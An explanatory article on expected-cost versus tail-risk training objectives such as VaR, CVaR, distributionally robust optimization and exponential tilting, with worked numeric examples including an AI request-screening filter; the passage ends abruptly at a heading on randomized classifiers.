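# Expected Cost or Tail Risk: Training Objectives for Rare Catastrophic Errors

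## What is the difference between minimizing average cost and minimizing tail risk?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting it to minimize a number called the training objective. The usual objective averages the model's error over all the training examples, while a tail-risk objective averages it over only the examples where the error is largest. The choice between the two has drawn most attention for systems in which some errors do far more harm than others.

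A filter that screens requests to an online AI service is a system of this kind. It is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, in this case "answer" and "refuse". It can err by refusing a harmless request, which annoys a user, or by letting through a request for help with building a weapon. Suppose the operator assigns a cost of 1 unit to each needless refusal and 5,000 to each dangerous miss. Over 10,000 requests, filter A refuses 97 harmless ones and misses 3 dangerous ones, while filter B refuses 599 harmless ones and misses 1 dangerous one.

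Filter A errs on 1% of requests and filter B on 6%, so A is better if we only count errors. But A's errors cost 15,097 units in total and B's cost 5,599, or about 1.51 and 0.56 per request, so B has the lower average cost. This comparison accounts for the cost of each error but still takes a plain average. A tail-risk objective also changes how the costs of separate cases are combined into one number.

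### Losses, costs and averages

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on one case. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, write it as ℓ(h; z), the penalty for model h on case z. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A cost weight multiplies the loss on a case by the stated cost of an error there. Expected cost is the average of these weighted losses over all the cases the model may be given, written E[c(Z) · ℓ(h; Z)], where Z is a random case, c(Z) is the cost of an error on that case, ℓ is the zero-one loss and E is the average over draws of Z.

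Nobody can compute that average directly, because it includes cases that have not yet occurred. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) instead uses the average over the n training examples, and picks the model with the lowest value of (1/n) Σ c(zᵢ) · ℓ(h; zᵢ). Holland and Tanabe stress that connecting the two averages requires assuming that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases.

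Most training methods follow the slope of the loss downhill, but the zero-one loss has no useful slope because a tiny adjustment to the model usually changes none of its answers. Practitioners therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a substitute that does have a useful slope. The most common is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

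The choice of surrogate loss matters for a tail objective because the objective ranks cases by that loss. Under plain cross-entropy, a harmless request that the filter gave only a 1% chance of being harmless has a loss of 4.6. A weapon request that it gave a 40% chance of being dangerous, and therefore let through, has a loss of only 0.92, so the less serious error ranks as worse. Adding the cost weights changes the losses to 4.6 and about 4,580, which corrects the order. Without cost weights, a tail objective gives the most weight to confident mistakes, which may not be the most harmful ones.

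### One hundred losses

A model's losses across cases form a distribution, and the mean is only one way to summarize it. Suppose that out of 100 cases, one has a loss of 50, nine have a loss of 2 and ninety have a loss of 0.1. The total is 50 + 18 + 9 = 77, so the mean is 0.77, and the case with a loss of 50 accounts for nearly two thirds of it.

The alternatives to the mean require choosing how much of the distribution counts as the tail. The tail fraction α is this share of worst cases, so α = 0.05 refers to the worst 5%. Conventions differ between fields, and *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) writes the same level as 0.95, as do many works in finance and operations research.

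Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss threshold that at most a fraction α of cases exceed, which is the 1 − α quantile of the loss distribution. In the list of 100, the VaR at α = 5% is 2, because only one case exceeds 2, while ten cases, or 10%, exceed any threshold from 0.1 to just below 2.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. The five worst losses in the list are 50, 2, 2, 2 and 2. They add up to 58, which makes the CVaR at 5% equal to 11.6. In symbols, with L for the loss,

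CVaR_α(L) = VaR_α(L) + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − VaR_α(L))].

The second term is the average amount by which losses exceed the threshold, divided by the tail fraction. Here only one case in a hundred exceeds the threshold of 2, and it does so by 48. The average excess over all cases is therefore 0.48, which again gives 2 + 0.48/0.05 = 11.6.

A common shortcut for calculating CVaR, averaging every loss at or above the VaR, can fail when several losses equal the VaR. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (Soma and Yoshida, 2020) uses this formula, though it correctly describes CVaR in words as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses. The two agree when losses vary continuously. In the list of 100, ten cases are at or above 2, and their average is 6.8, which is not the CVaR. Taking only the losses strictly above 2 gives 50, which is also wrong. *Portfolio optimization with conditional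 value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) gives the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the losses that exceed it. In this list, a fifth of the weight falls on 50 and four fifths on 2.

Shrinking α moves the CVaR from the mean of the list to its maximum:

| Tail fraction α | Cases in the tail | Sum of their losses | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
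| 100% | 100 | 77 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 50 | 72 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 20 | 69 | 3.45 |
| 10% | 10 | 68 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 5 | 58 | 11.6 |
| 2% | 2 | 52 | 26 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 | 50 |

For a sample of n losses, this means averaging the k largest, where k = αn. Holland and Tanabe point out that k = n gives the ordinary mean and k = 1 gives the maximum. If k is not a whole number, the exact definition counts a fraction of one loss. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler estimate that rounds k up. For α = 2.5% in the list above, the exact CVaR is 21.2 and the rounded version is 18, but this gap closes as the sample grows. Below α = 1%, the CVaR of these 100 losses stays at 50, the largest loss in the list.

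The VaR, by contrast, is 2 at both α = 5% and α = 1%. If the largest loss rises from 50 to 5,000, the VaR at 5% remains 2, while the mean rises to 50.27 and the CVaR at 5% to 1,001.6. The VaR is a quantile, so it reflects how often losses exceed a threshold but not by how much.

Royset gives an example in which ignoring the size of the worst losses reverses a decision. Two options have the same mean loss and the same standard deviation, but the first can lose as much as 1, while the second never loses more than 1/3. At a tail fraction of 20%, the VaR is 0.106 for the first option and 0.122 for the second, so VaR narrowly favors the first. CVaR clearly favors the second, at 0.230 compared with 0.404 for the first.

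### From finance and operations research to machine learning

Averaging is the much older idea. Holland and Tanabe trace it to letters of the Bernoulli family and Gabriel Cramer in the early 18th century, and to the puzzle now called the St. Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 ducats if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The average payment is infinite, yet it seems irrational to pay a large sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the money instead of the money itself. In the 20th century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality must rank uncertain prospects by their expected utility, which is the average of some such function of the outcomes.

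CVaR came out of practical difficulties in finance with VaR, which by the late 1990s was a very popular measure of how much a portfolio might lose. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, listed VaR's defects, including that two portfolios together can have a higher VaR than the sum of their separate VaRs, as if diversification added risk. Royset gives an example with two independent investments, each of which loses 2 dollars per dollar committed with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 1. For a stake of 1 million dollars and α = 10%, minimizing VaR puts everything into one investment, and the resulting VaR is minus 1 million, which represents a gain. Minimizing CVaR splits the money evenly, which cuts the chance of losing 2 million from 10% to 1% and lowers the CVaR from 2 million to 650,000.

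Rockafellar and Uryasev acknowledged that similar measures already existed in stochastic programming, the part of operations research that deals with optimization under uncertainty. They added a practical way to minimize CVaR, using a formula that avoids computing the VaR first, and expected it to be useful outside finance. Their first derivation assumed losses that vary continuously. A follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covered lists with ties like the one above. The measure then spread to engineering design, reliability analysis and defense planning, where "superquantile" became an alternative name. According to Royset, the new name was meant to free the concept from financial vocabulary.

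Some machine learning researchers used CVaR without realizing it. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) traces one example to 2000, when a variant of the support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, was introduced. A 2016 paper showed that training this variant could be read as minimizing CVaR. A 2017 method for training on the average of the k largest losses was also presented without mention of CVaR, though on a sample that average is the CVaR. Other researchers adopted CVaR deliberately, for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for fairness between groups of people. By October 2026, Löhr and colleagues had described it as a common metric in risk-averse machine learning.

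### What each objective trades away

The argument for minimizing average cost is that it counts every case at its stated cost. A miss that costs 5,000 counts as much as 5,000 needless refusals, and over many cases the model with the lowest expected cost also tends to have the lowest total cost. Royset, who mostly writes in favor of risk aversion, accepts using the average for decisions that recur often, if variation in performance matters little and the probabilities used to compute the average are reliable.

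The argument for minimizing tail risk is that some losses should not be traded for small gains elsewhere. Soma and Yoshida observe that a bankrupt firm or a destroyed robot cannot continue and recover the loss. Löhr and colleagues similarly note that a medical treatment policy that works well on average may still give an individual patient disastrous care. People disagree about whether these reasons still justify minimizing tail risk when the stated costs already include the ruin or the death.

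Suppose a new model changes the list of 100 losses by cutting the ninety small ones from 0.1 to zero and raising the largest from 50 to 58. The mean improves slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76, so the new model is better under ERM. The CVaR at 5% worsens from 11.6 to 13.2, so it is worse under a tail objective. Suppose instead that the new model keeps the ten largest losses the same but raises the ninety small ones from 0.1 to 1.9 each. The mean triples to 2.39, but the CVaR at 5% is still 11.6 because none of those ninety cases is among the worst five. Under an objective that consists of CVaR alone, this model is as good as the original.

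## How do tail-risk objectives work?

Computing CVaR from its definition requires finding the VaR first, and the VaR moves whenever training changes the model. Rockafellar and Uryasev got around this by treating the threshold as one more number to optimize:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of ( t + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − t)] ).

This is the earlier formula for CVaR with any candidate threshold t in place of the VaR. Take again the 100 losses of which one is 50, nine are 2 and ninety are 0.1, with α = 5%:

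| Threshold t | Average excess over t | Excess divided by 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

The total is lowest at t = 2, which is the VaR, and the lowest total is the CVaR of 11.6.

This holds in general. Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts it from the excess of every loss above t, so the total changes at the rate 1 − P(L > t)/α. Raising t lowers the total while more than a fraction α of losses exceed t, and increases it once fewer than α do. The minimum is therefore where the share of losses above t crosses α, which is how the VaR is defined. In the list, 10% of losses exceed any t between 0.1 and 2, so the rate there is 1 − 10%/5% = −1. Only 1% exceed a t just above 2, where the rate is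 +0.8. If exactly α of the losses exceed a whole range of thresholds, the total is flat over that range and the VaR is its left end.

In practice, this lets a program minimize over the model and the threshold at the same time. If each loss is convex in the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one), the combined expression is convex too. The VaR can be non-convex even when each loss is convex, so minimizing it directly can leave a method stuck in one of many local minima.

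### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR also has a formula with no threshold in it. An ordinary mean over N examples gives each one a weight of 1/N. Suppose an adversary may change the weights, provided that they still add up to 1 and that none exceeds 1/α times its normal value. The highest average the adversary can reach is the CVaR:

CVaR_α(L) = max over q of Σ qᵢLᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αN) and Σ qᵢ = 1.

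With 100 losses and α = 5%, the normal weight is 0.01 and the cap is 0.2. The adversary does best by putting a weight of 0.2 on the loss of 50 and on each of four losses of 2, which again gives 10 + 1.6 = 11.6.

The two formulas agree for any list of losses. For any permitted weights and any threshold t, the reweighted average equals t + Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ − t). Replacing the negative terms in the sum with zero cannot lower it, and neither can then raising every weight to its cap. These steps give t + (1/αN) Σ max(0, Lᵢ − t), the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimize, so no reweighted average can exceed any value of that expression. The two are equal when t is the VaR and the adversary gives the full cap to every loss above t, nothing to losses below it, and the remaining weight to losses equal to it.

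The reweighting formula makes CVaR a case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the average loss under the worst reweighting in a stated set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For CVaR at 5%, the set includes every reweighting that makes no kind of case more than 20 times as common as in the training data. A low CVaR therefore limits the average loss on every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of cases.

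### One training step

Neural networks learn from minibatches, small random samples of the training data. In an ordinary training step, the program runs the model on a minibatch, computes the gradient of each example's loss (the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest), and moves the parameters against the average gradient.

A CVaR step also starts by computing every loss in the batch. The program then finds the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, and uses gradients only from the losses above it. With a batch of B examples, the step follows

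(1/(αB)) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ, summed over the examples with ℓᵢ > t.

The other examples have no effect on that step. If the 100 losses above form one batch, the loss of 50 gets a fifth of the weight and the nine losses tied at 2 share the rest. In *Superquantile-based learning*, Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui (2022) show that any split among the tied examples gives a valid direction when the losses are convex. They also find the threshold without sorting the batch, so the selection takes time proportional to the batch size.

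A program can keep the threshold t as a trainable number instead of finding a new threshold for each batch. It raises t slightly when more than a fraction α of the batch's losses exceed t and lowers it when fewer do.

*Superquantiles at Work* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with a toy regression in which four fifths of the data follow one curve and one fifth follow a very different one. Training on CVaR at α = 10% instead of the mean cut the 95th percentile of the prediction errors from 24.00 to 17.83 but raised the mean error from 7.23 to 10.62.

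A classifier can also lower its CVaR by spreading probability evenly across the classes. Consider a two-class model that gives 99% probability to its answer every time and is wrong in 1% of cases. Its cross-entropy averages 0.056, but its CVaR at 1% is 4.6. A model that always gives each class 50% has a loss of 0.69 on every case, so its CVaR is 0.69 at any α, and it scores better on the tail objective. When Curi and colleagues trained models directly on the threshold formula with α = 1% on standard classification datasets, the models had low CVaR but poor accuracy, because their predictions were close to uniform.

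### Why small batches cause trouble

The mean loss of a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the mean loss over all the data, meaning it is right on average. The CVaR of a batch, however, is too low on average. Suppose a program draws batches at random, with replacement, from the list of 100 losses, whose CVaR at 5% is 11.6. In a batch of 10, the worst 5% amounts to half an example, so the batch's CVaR is its largest loss. About 90% of these batches don't include the loss of 50, and the average CVaR across all batches of 10 is 5.9. With batches of 20 the average is 10.5, and with batches of 100 it is 11.58.

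The error always has the same sign because each batch uses the threshold that best suits its own losses, whereas the true CVaR uses one threshold for all the data. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall is at most of the order of M/√(αn), where M is the largest possible loss, α is the tail fraction and n is the batch size. A tail fraction ten times smaller therefore requires a batch ten times larger to keep the same guarantee.

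Gradient noise is a separate problem, and it is worst when t stays fixed from batch to batch. Curi and colleagues point out that only about a fraction α of a random batch then contributes any gradient, and that the formula multiplies those gradients by 1/α. At α = 1%, about 72% of batches of 32 contain no example from the worst 1%, so they provide no gradient. In the remaining batches, the gradients from the worst examples are multiplied by 100.

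Smoothing reduces the instability caused by abrupt changes in an example's weight when its loss crosses the threshold. It subtracts a small penalty for unequal weights from the reweighting formula, so an example's weight rises gradually as its loss grows. *Superquantile-based learning* uses the penalty μ Σ(qᵢ − 1/N)², and Laguel and colleagues show that this lowers the objective by at most μ/2. A smooth objective also allows faster gradient methods. However, smoothing does not put more rare examples into the batch.

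Curi and colleagues' adaptive sampling method treats training as a game between a learner, which adjusts the model, and a sampler, which picks the examples. The sampler starts by drawing all examples equally often, as in ERM. After each draw, it raises that example's future probability by an amount that grows with the loss, and a cap of about 1/(αN) keeps the probabilities within the limits of the reweighting formula. The learner takes ordinary gradient steps on the sampled examples, so no gradient needs to be multiplied by 1/α. In their image-classification tests, this method reached 85% training accuracy in 7 passes over the data, compared with 9 for ERM and 21 for a smoothed CVaR. The plain threshold method never exceeded 70%.

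Levy and colleagues studied how much computation the problem requires. For convex losses, ERM comes within ε of the best achievable value after on the order of 1/ε² gradient computations. For training the threshold as a parameter, the bound was on the order of 1/(α²ε²). They reduced this to 1/(αε²) and proved that no method that samples examples at random can do much better in the worst case. At α = 1%, this lowers the bound from roughly 10,000 times that of ERM to roughly 100 times.

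Their best guarantee relies on multilevel Monte Carlo. Each step starts with the gradient from a small batch and adds a correction from a larger batch of random size, with each doubling in size half as likely as the one before. The correction is the difference between the gradient on the whole larger batch and the average of the gradients on its two halves, scaled up to compensate for how rarely that size occurs. On average, the step matches the gradient from one very large batch but takes much less computation.

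Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using handwritten and typed digits and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ordinary batches of a well-chosen size trained faster than the multilevel steps because those steps, though unbiased, were very noisy. With almost every objective, the bias from ordinary batches did little harm once they held more than 10 examples. The batch estimates of the objective were about as biased as the theory predicts, but the models that minimized the biased and exact objectives were much alike. Using the full dataset at each step took 9 to 36 times as much computation as using batches of 50 to 5,000 examples. These results are encouraging for moderate tail fractions, but they cover only linear classifiers.

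### The cost for large models

For a large network, the main expense is finding the high-loss examples, since the program must run the model on many candidates and then discard most of them. Du, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PERO*, measured this on a pretrained transformer that classifies encrypted network traffic. They also tested a cheaper method, in which a small second network predicts each candidate's loss and the large model trains only on those with the highest predictions. Their results on one dataset, with α = 10%, were:

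| Training method | Seconds per step | GPU memory | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.864 | 11.59 GB | 97.68% | 76.83% |
| CVaR | 1.568 | 26.18 GB | 98.22% | 82.17% |
| Small network selects examples | 0.826 | 11.75 GB | 98.60% | 86.00% |

CVaR took 1.8 times as long per step as ERM and used 2.3 times the memory, but the small network removed nearly all of this extra time and memory. The three accuracies in the last column follow almost exactly from the overall accuracies, so they are not separate evidence of a safer tail. If all of a model's errors fall among its worst 10% of cases, its error rate there is ten times its overall error rate, so 2.32% overall becomes 23.2%.

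The small network's predictions were also rough. Their correlation with the true losses settled at around 0.5 to 0.6, and 65% to 70% of the 16 examples it ranked highest were among the 16 with the highest true losses. The method therefore trains on examples that are probably hard, so it only approximates CVaR. The classifier is far smaller than current language models, and these ratios may not carry over to them.

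In *Optimization with Superquantile Constraints*, Cui's solver exploits the fact that most examples drop out of the CVaR calculation. Second-order methods use the curvature of the objective as well as its slope, and normally require too much computation when there are many examples. With CVaR, the curvature calculation involves only the few examples tied at the threshold and one combined term for the rest of the tail. The solver handles only convex problems so far, and Cui lists neural networks as a future extension.

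### Other ways to weight large losses

CVaR gives equal weight to every loss above the threshold and none to those below. Several other objectives also give more weight to large losses but distribute it differently. In the formulas below, L₍₁₎ is the largest loss, L₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on.

The average top-k loss, (1/k)(L₍₁₎ + … + L₍ₖ₎), is the CVaR of a sample. The maximum loss, L₍₁₎, is the case k = 1, which puts all the weight on a single example.

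Acerbi (2002) introduced spectral risk measures in *Spectral measures of risk* to express an investor's own degree of risk aversion. They have the form Σ φᵢL₍ᵢ₎, where L₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest loss. The weights φᵢ add up to 1 and depend only on a loss's rank. If the weights never increase as the losses get smaller, the measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions.

The simplest useful example is a mixture of mean and CVaR, (1 − w) · E[L] + w · CVaR_α(L). Every loss keeps at least a fraction 1 − w of its normal weight, so changes outside the tail still affect the objective. In the list of 100, raising the ninety small losses from 0.1 to 1.9 leaves CVaR unchanged but increases an equal mixture from 6.185 to 6.995.

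Chi-squared DRO replaces the cap on each weight with a limit ρ on how far the weights as a whole may depart from equality:

max over q of Σ qᵢLᵢ, where (1/2N) Σ (Nqᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ, with qᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵢ = 1.

Above a cutoff, the worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss. When ρ is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the objective equals the mean loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss. A variant replaces the limit with a penalty, subtracting a multiple of the same measure of departure.

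Exponential tilting, also called entropic risk, uses

(1/γ) · log( (1/N) Σ exp(γLᵢ) ),

where γ sets the strength of the tilt. Li (2021), in *Tilted empirical risk minimization*, shows that each example's gradient then has a weight proportional to exp(γLᵢ). The objective approaches the mean as γ shrinks to zero and the maximum as γ grows. It is smooth throughout, and Li reports that training costs at most twice as much as ERM. A negative γ plays down large losses instead, which can help when they come from wrong labels.

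The following table applies these objectives to the 100 losses. The last three columns give the weight on a single loss of each size, as a multiple of its weight in the ordinary mean.

| Objective | Value | Loss of 50 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 5%, or average of top 5 | 11.6 | 20 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Maximum | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the CVaRs at 1%, 5% and 10% | 22.8 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
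| Equal mixture of mean and CVaR at 5% | 6.19 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared DRO, ρ = 0.5 | 5.75 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| Exponential tilting, γ = 0.1 | 9.18 | 59.3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

For CVaR and the objectives built from it, the nine tied losses of 2 share their weight equally.

Tilting is by far the most sensitive to the size of the largest loss. If that loss rises from 50 to 5,000, the example's weight under CVaR at 5% is still 20 times normal, because the cap depends only on α, but tilting with γ = 0.1 gives the example almost all of the weight. The choice of γ matters just as much. On the original list, the tilted value is 0.92 at γ = 0.01 and 45.4 at γ = 1.

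### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. With R for the measure and L and L′ for two losses, they are:

- **Monotonicity:** if L is never greater than L′, then R(L) ≤ R(L′). A model that does at least as well on every case never ranks worse.
- **Translation invariance:** R(L + c) = R(L) + c for any constant c. A fixed charge on every case raises the risk by exactly that charge.
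- **Positive homogeneity:** R(aL) = a · R(L) for any a > 0. Stating costs in cents instead of dollars does not change the ranking of models.
- **Subadditivity:** R(L + L′) ≤ R(L) + R(L′). Two sources of harm together carry no more risk than the sum of their separate risks.

The objective "mean plus one standard deviation" violates monotonicity because reducing a loss can worsen the score. A model with a loss of 100 on each of 100 cases scores 100. If one of those losses drops to zero, the mean falls to 99, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 9.95, so the score worsens to 108.95. Chi-squared DRO avoids this because its weights cannot be negative.

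Kuhn and colleagues describe how these axioms connect to DRO. Apart from a technical continuity condition, a measure is coherent exactly when it is a worst-case average over some fixed set of probability distributions. For the mean, the set contains only the original distribution. For the maximum, it contains every reweighting of the examples, and for CVaR, every reweighting within its cap. Chi-squared DRO with a fixed limit ρ is also coherent, as is Group DRO, where the adversary can only shift weight between named groups. Spectral measures are coherent when larger losses never get less weight than smaller ones, which covers mixtures of mean and CVaR. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* confirms that CVaR remains coherent for finite samples with ties.

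VaR fails subadditivity. Exponential tilting satisfies the first two axioms but fails homogeneity and subadditivity. Under homogeneity, doubling every loss in the list of 100 would double the tilted value, but at γ = 0.1 it rises from 9.18 to 54.0. Anyone who uses tilting must therefore choose γ again whenever the unit of cost changes. The penalized version of chi-squared DRO has the same defect. Some theorists drop homogeneity and replace subadditivity with convexity, which lets them accept such measures.

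The axioms give no reason to prefer CVaR to expected cost, because the mean satisfies all four.

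## When does a tail-risk objective choose a different model from expected cost?

A model's expected cost is the sum of the loss inside the worst fraction α of cases and the loss outside it:

E[L] = α · CVaR_α(L) + R_α(L),

where R_α is the total loss of the cases outside the tail, divided by the number of all cases. In the list of 100 losses with α = 5%, the CVaR is 11.6 and the other 95 losses add up to 19, so the mean is 0.05 × 11.6 + 0.19 = 0.77. Minimizing expected cost minimizes the whole sum, while minimizing CVaR ignores R_α. The two objectives can therefore rank two models differently only if the models differ in R_α.

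### When few cases have any loss

Suppose that losses are never negative and that at most a fraction α of cases has any loss at all. Then at most a fraction α of losses exceeds 0, while every loss exceeds any negative threshold, so the VaR is 0. Putting this into the formula for CVaR gives

CVaR_α(L) = 0 + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − 0)] = E[L]/α.

The tail contains every case with a loss, so R_α is zero and CVaR equals expected cost divided by α. Because α is fixed, the model with the lowest expected cost among those that meet the condition also has the lowest CVaR.

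Both of the request filters described earlier meet this condition at α = 10%, since filter A errs on 1% of requests and filter B on 6%. Their CVaRs are 15.1 and 5.6, ten times their expected costs of 1.51 and 0.56, so both objectives favor filter B. The two objectives would also agree with each other if a dangerous miss cost 5 million instead of 5,000. The equality between CVaR and ten times the expected cost depends on the loss being exactly zero on most cases, as a stated cost of errors is. Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, so for a model trained on it the equality is at best approximate.

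### Where the objectives disagree

The two objectives can select different models only if at least one model errs on more than a fraction α of cases. Suppose model A causes a catastrophe costing 10,000 with probability 0.0001 and makes an error costing 1 with probability 0.05. Model B causes the same catastrophe with probability 0.00005 but makes the small error with probability 0.8. No case has both kinds of error. A's expected cost is 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 and B's is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so minimizing expected cost selects A.

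At α = 1%, A's tail consists of its catastrophes (0.01% of cases) and small errors (another 0.99%). Its CVaR is (1 + 0.0099)/0.01, or about 101. B's CVaR is (0.5 + 0.00995)/0.01, or about 51, so minimizing CVaR selects B.

The reversal comes from the small errors outside the tail. They add 0.04 to A's expected cost and 0.79 to B's, and this difference of 0.75 exceeds the 0.50 that B saves inside the tail.

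The choice of α decides which model wins:

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.05 | 1.30 | A |
| 60% | 1.75 | 1.83 | A |
| 10% | 10.5 | 6.0 | B |
| 1% | 101 | 51 | B |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 5,000.5 | B |
| 0.005% | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie |

The ranking of the two models reverses at an α of about 55%. When α is 0.005% or less, each model's tail contains only catastrophes, so having half as many as A no longer improves B's score.

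Over a million cases, choosing B instead of A prevents 50 catastrophes and adds 750,000 small errors. That is 15,000 small errors for each catastrophe prevented, although the stated costs make a catastrophe only 10,000 times as bad as a small error. People disagree about whether accepting that many small errors to prevent a catastrophe can ever be right.

### Errors that all cost the same

If every error has the same cost, this kind of reversal cannot happen at any α. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove this for deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. Suppose a classifier gets m of n examples wrong. In the reweighting formula, the adversary can put a weight of at most 1/(αn) on each wrong answer, and the weights cannot add up to more than 1. Right answers have a loss of zero and contribute nothing. Under the zero-one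 loss, this gives

CVaR_α = min(1, m/(αn)) = min(1, error rate/α).

This expression never falls as the error rate rises, so the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. If the lowest achievable error rate is below α, the two objectives have the same set of best classifiers. The published proof of this applies the formula "error rate/α" to every classifier, which is wrong for those that err on more than a fraction α of examples. The conclusion still holds, because those classifiers have a CVaR of 1 and cannot be among the best. If every classifier errs on at least a fraction α of examples, they all have a CVaR of 1, and minimizing CVaR gives no reason to prefer one over another.

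The formula does not cover models A and B, because their losses take three values: 0, 1 and 10,000.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for DRO with an f-divergence. An f-divergence measures how far a reweighting departs from equal weights. It is the average of f(r) over all cases, where r is a case's new weight as a multiple of its normal weight, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. In chi-squared DRO, f(r) is a multiple of (r − 1)², and for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence it is r log r.

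Under the zero-one loss, the adversary gains nothing by giving different weights to two wrong answers. Replacing both weights with their average leaves the total loss unchanged and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. The same is true of two right answers. The worst-case loss therefore depends only on the error rate, and Hu and colleagues show that it rises strictly with the error rate until it reaches 1. For chi-squared DRO at ρ = 0.5, an error rate p of up to 50% gives a worst-case error rate of p + √(p(1 − p)). Error rates of 1%, 2% and 10% become about 11%, 16% and 40%, so their order does not change.

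The training settings with the lowest error rate by this worst-case measure are therefore also those with the lowest ordinary error rate, so the measure doesn't help a practitioner choose between settings. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (Gupta, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to a large class of worst-case objectives in two-class problems. The best predictor for all of them is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class for each input.

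### Training on a surrogate loss

These proofs concern the zero-one loss, but training uses a surrogate loss, which can take any value in a range. The two objectives can then rank models differently even when all errors cost the same. As shown earlier, a model that always gives each class a probability of 50% can have a lower CVaR of cross-entropy than a model that is right 99% of the time.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless prove that minimizing many DRO objectives yields the Bayes classifier in an ideal case. They assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a differentiable f. The surrogate must be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimizing its average in this ideal case yields the Bayes classifier. Cross-entropy and its two-class version, the logistic loss, both qualify. The surrogate must also treat all classes alike, which rules out costs that differ by class.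 The theorem does not cover CVaR because its cap on the weights corresponds to an f that jumps from zero to infinity.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the DRO-trained classifier picks the less probable class for some input. It would do so only if the adversary had given that class enough extra weight to make it the more probable one. But the classifier's loss is higher on the class it did not pick, so the adversary could increase the loss by moving some weight back to that class. This change would stay within the adversary's limit because it brings the weights closer to equal. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

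Hu and colleagues describe the effect of DRO with limited data and limited models in terms of a "steeper" loss. A loss is steeper than another loss ℓ if its slope equals the slope of ℓ multiplied by h(ℓ), a non-negative factor that grows with ℓ. Any stationary point of two-class DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. The factor h comes from the adversary's weights, which rise with the loss.

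The exponential loss, for example, has h(ℓ) = e^ℓ. Its slope is 100 times that of the logistic loss when the model gives the right class a probability of 1%, but only 1.01 times when that probability is 99%.

In regression, practitioners often evaluate a model with the same loss they trained it on, so a steeper loss may improve robustness, though it also makes training more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues conclude that a steeper loss does more harm than good in classification. There it is just another surrogate for the error rate, so it makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making it more robust to shifts. In their tests of linear models, DRO with the KL divergence had a higher test error than ERM on all eight datasets. On the satellite-image dataset, the error was 30.8% with DRO and 25.2% with ERM. Their theorem implies that DRO's worst-case error rate was higher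 too.

This argument depends on all errors having the same cost. When costs differ, putting extra weight on large losses can change how a limited model trades off low-cost errors against high-cost ones.

### Randomized classifiers

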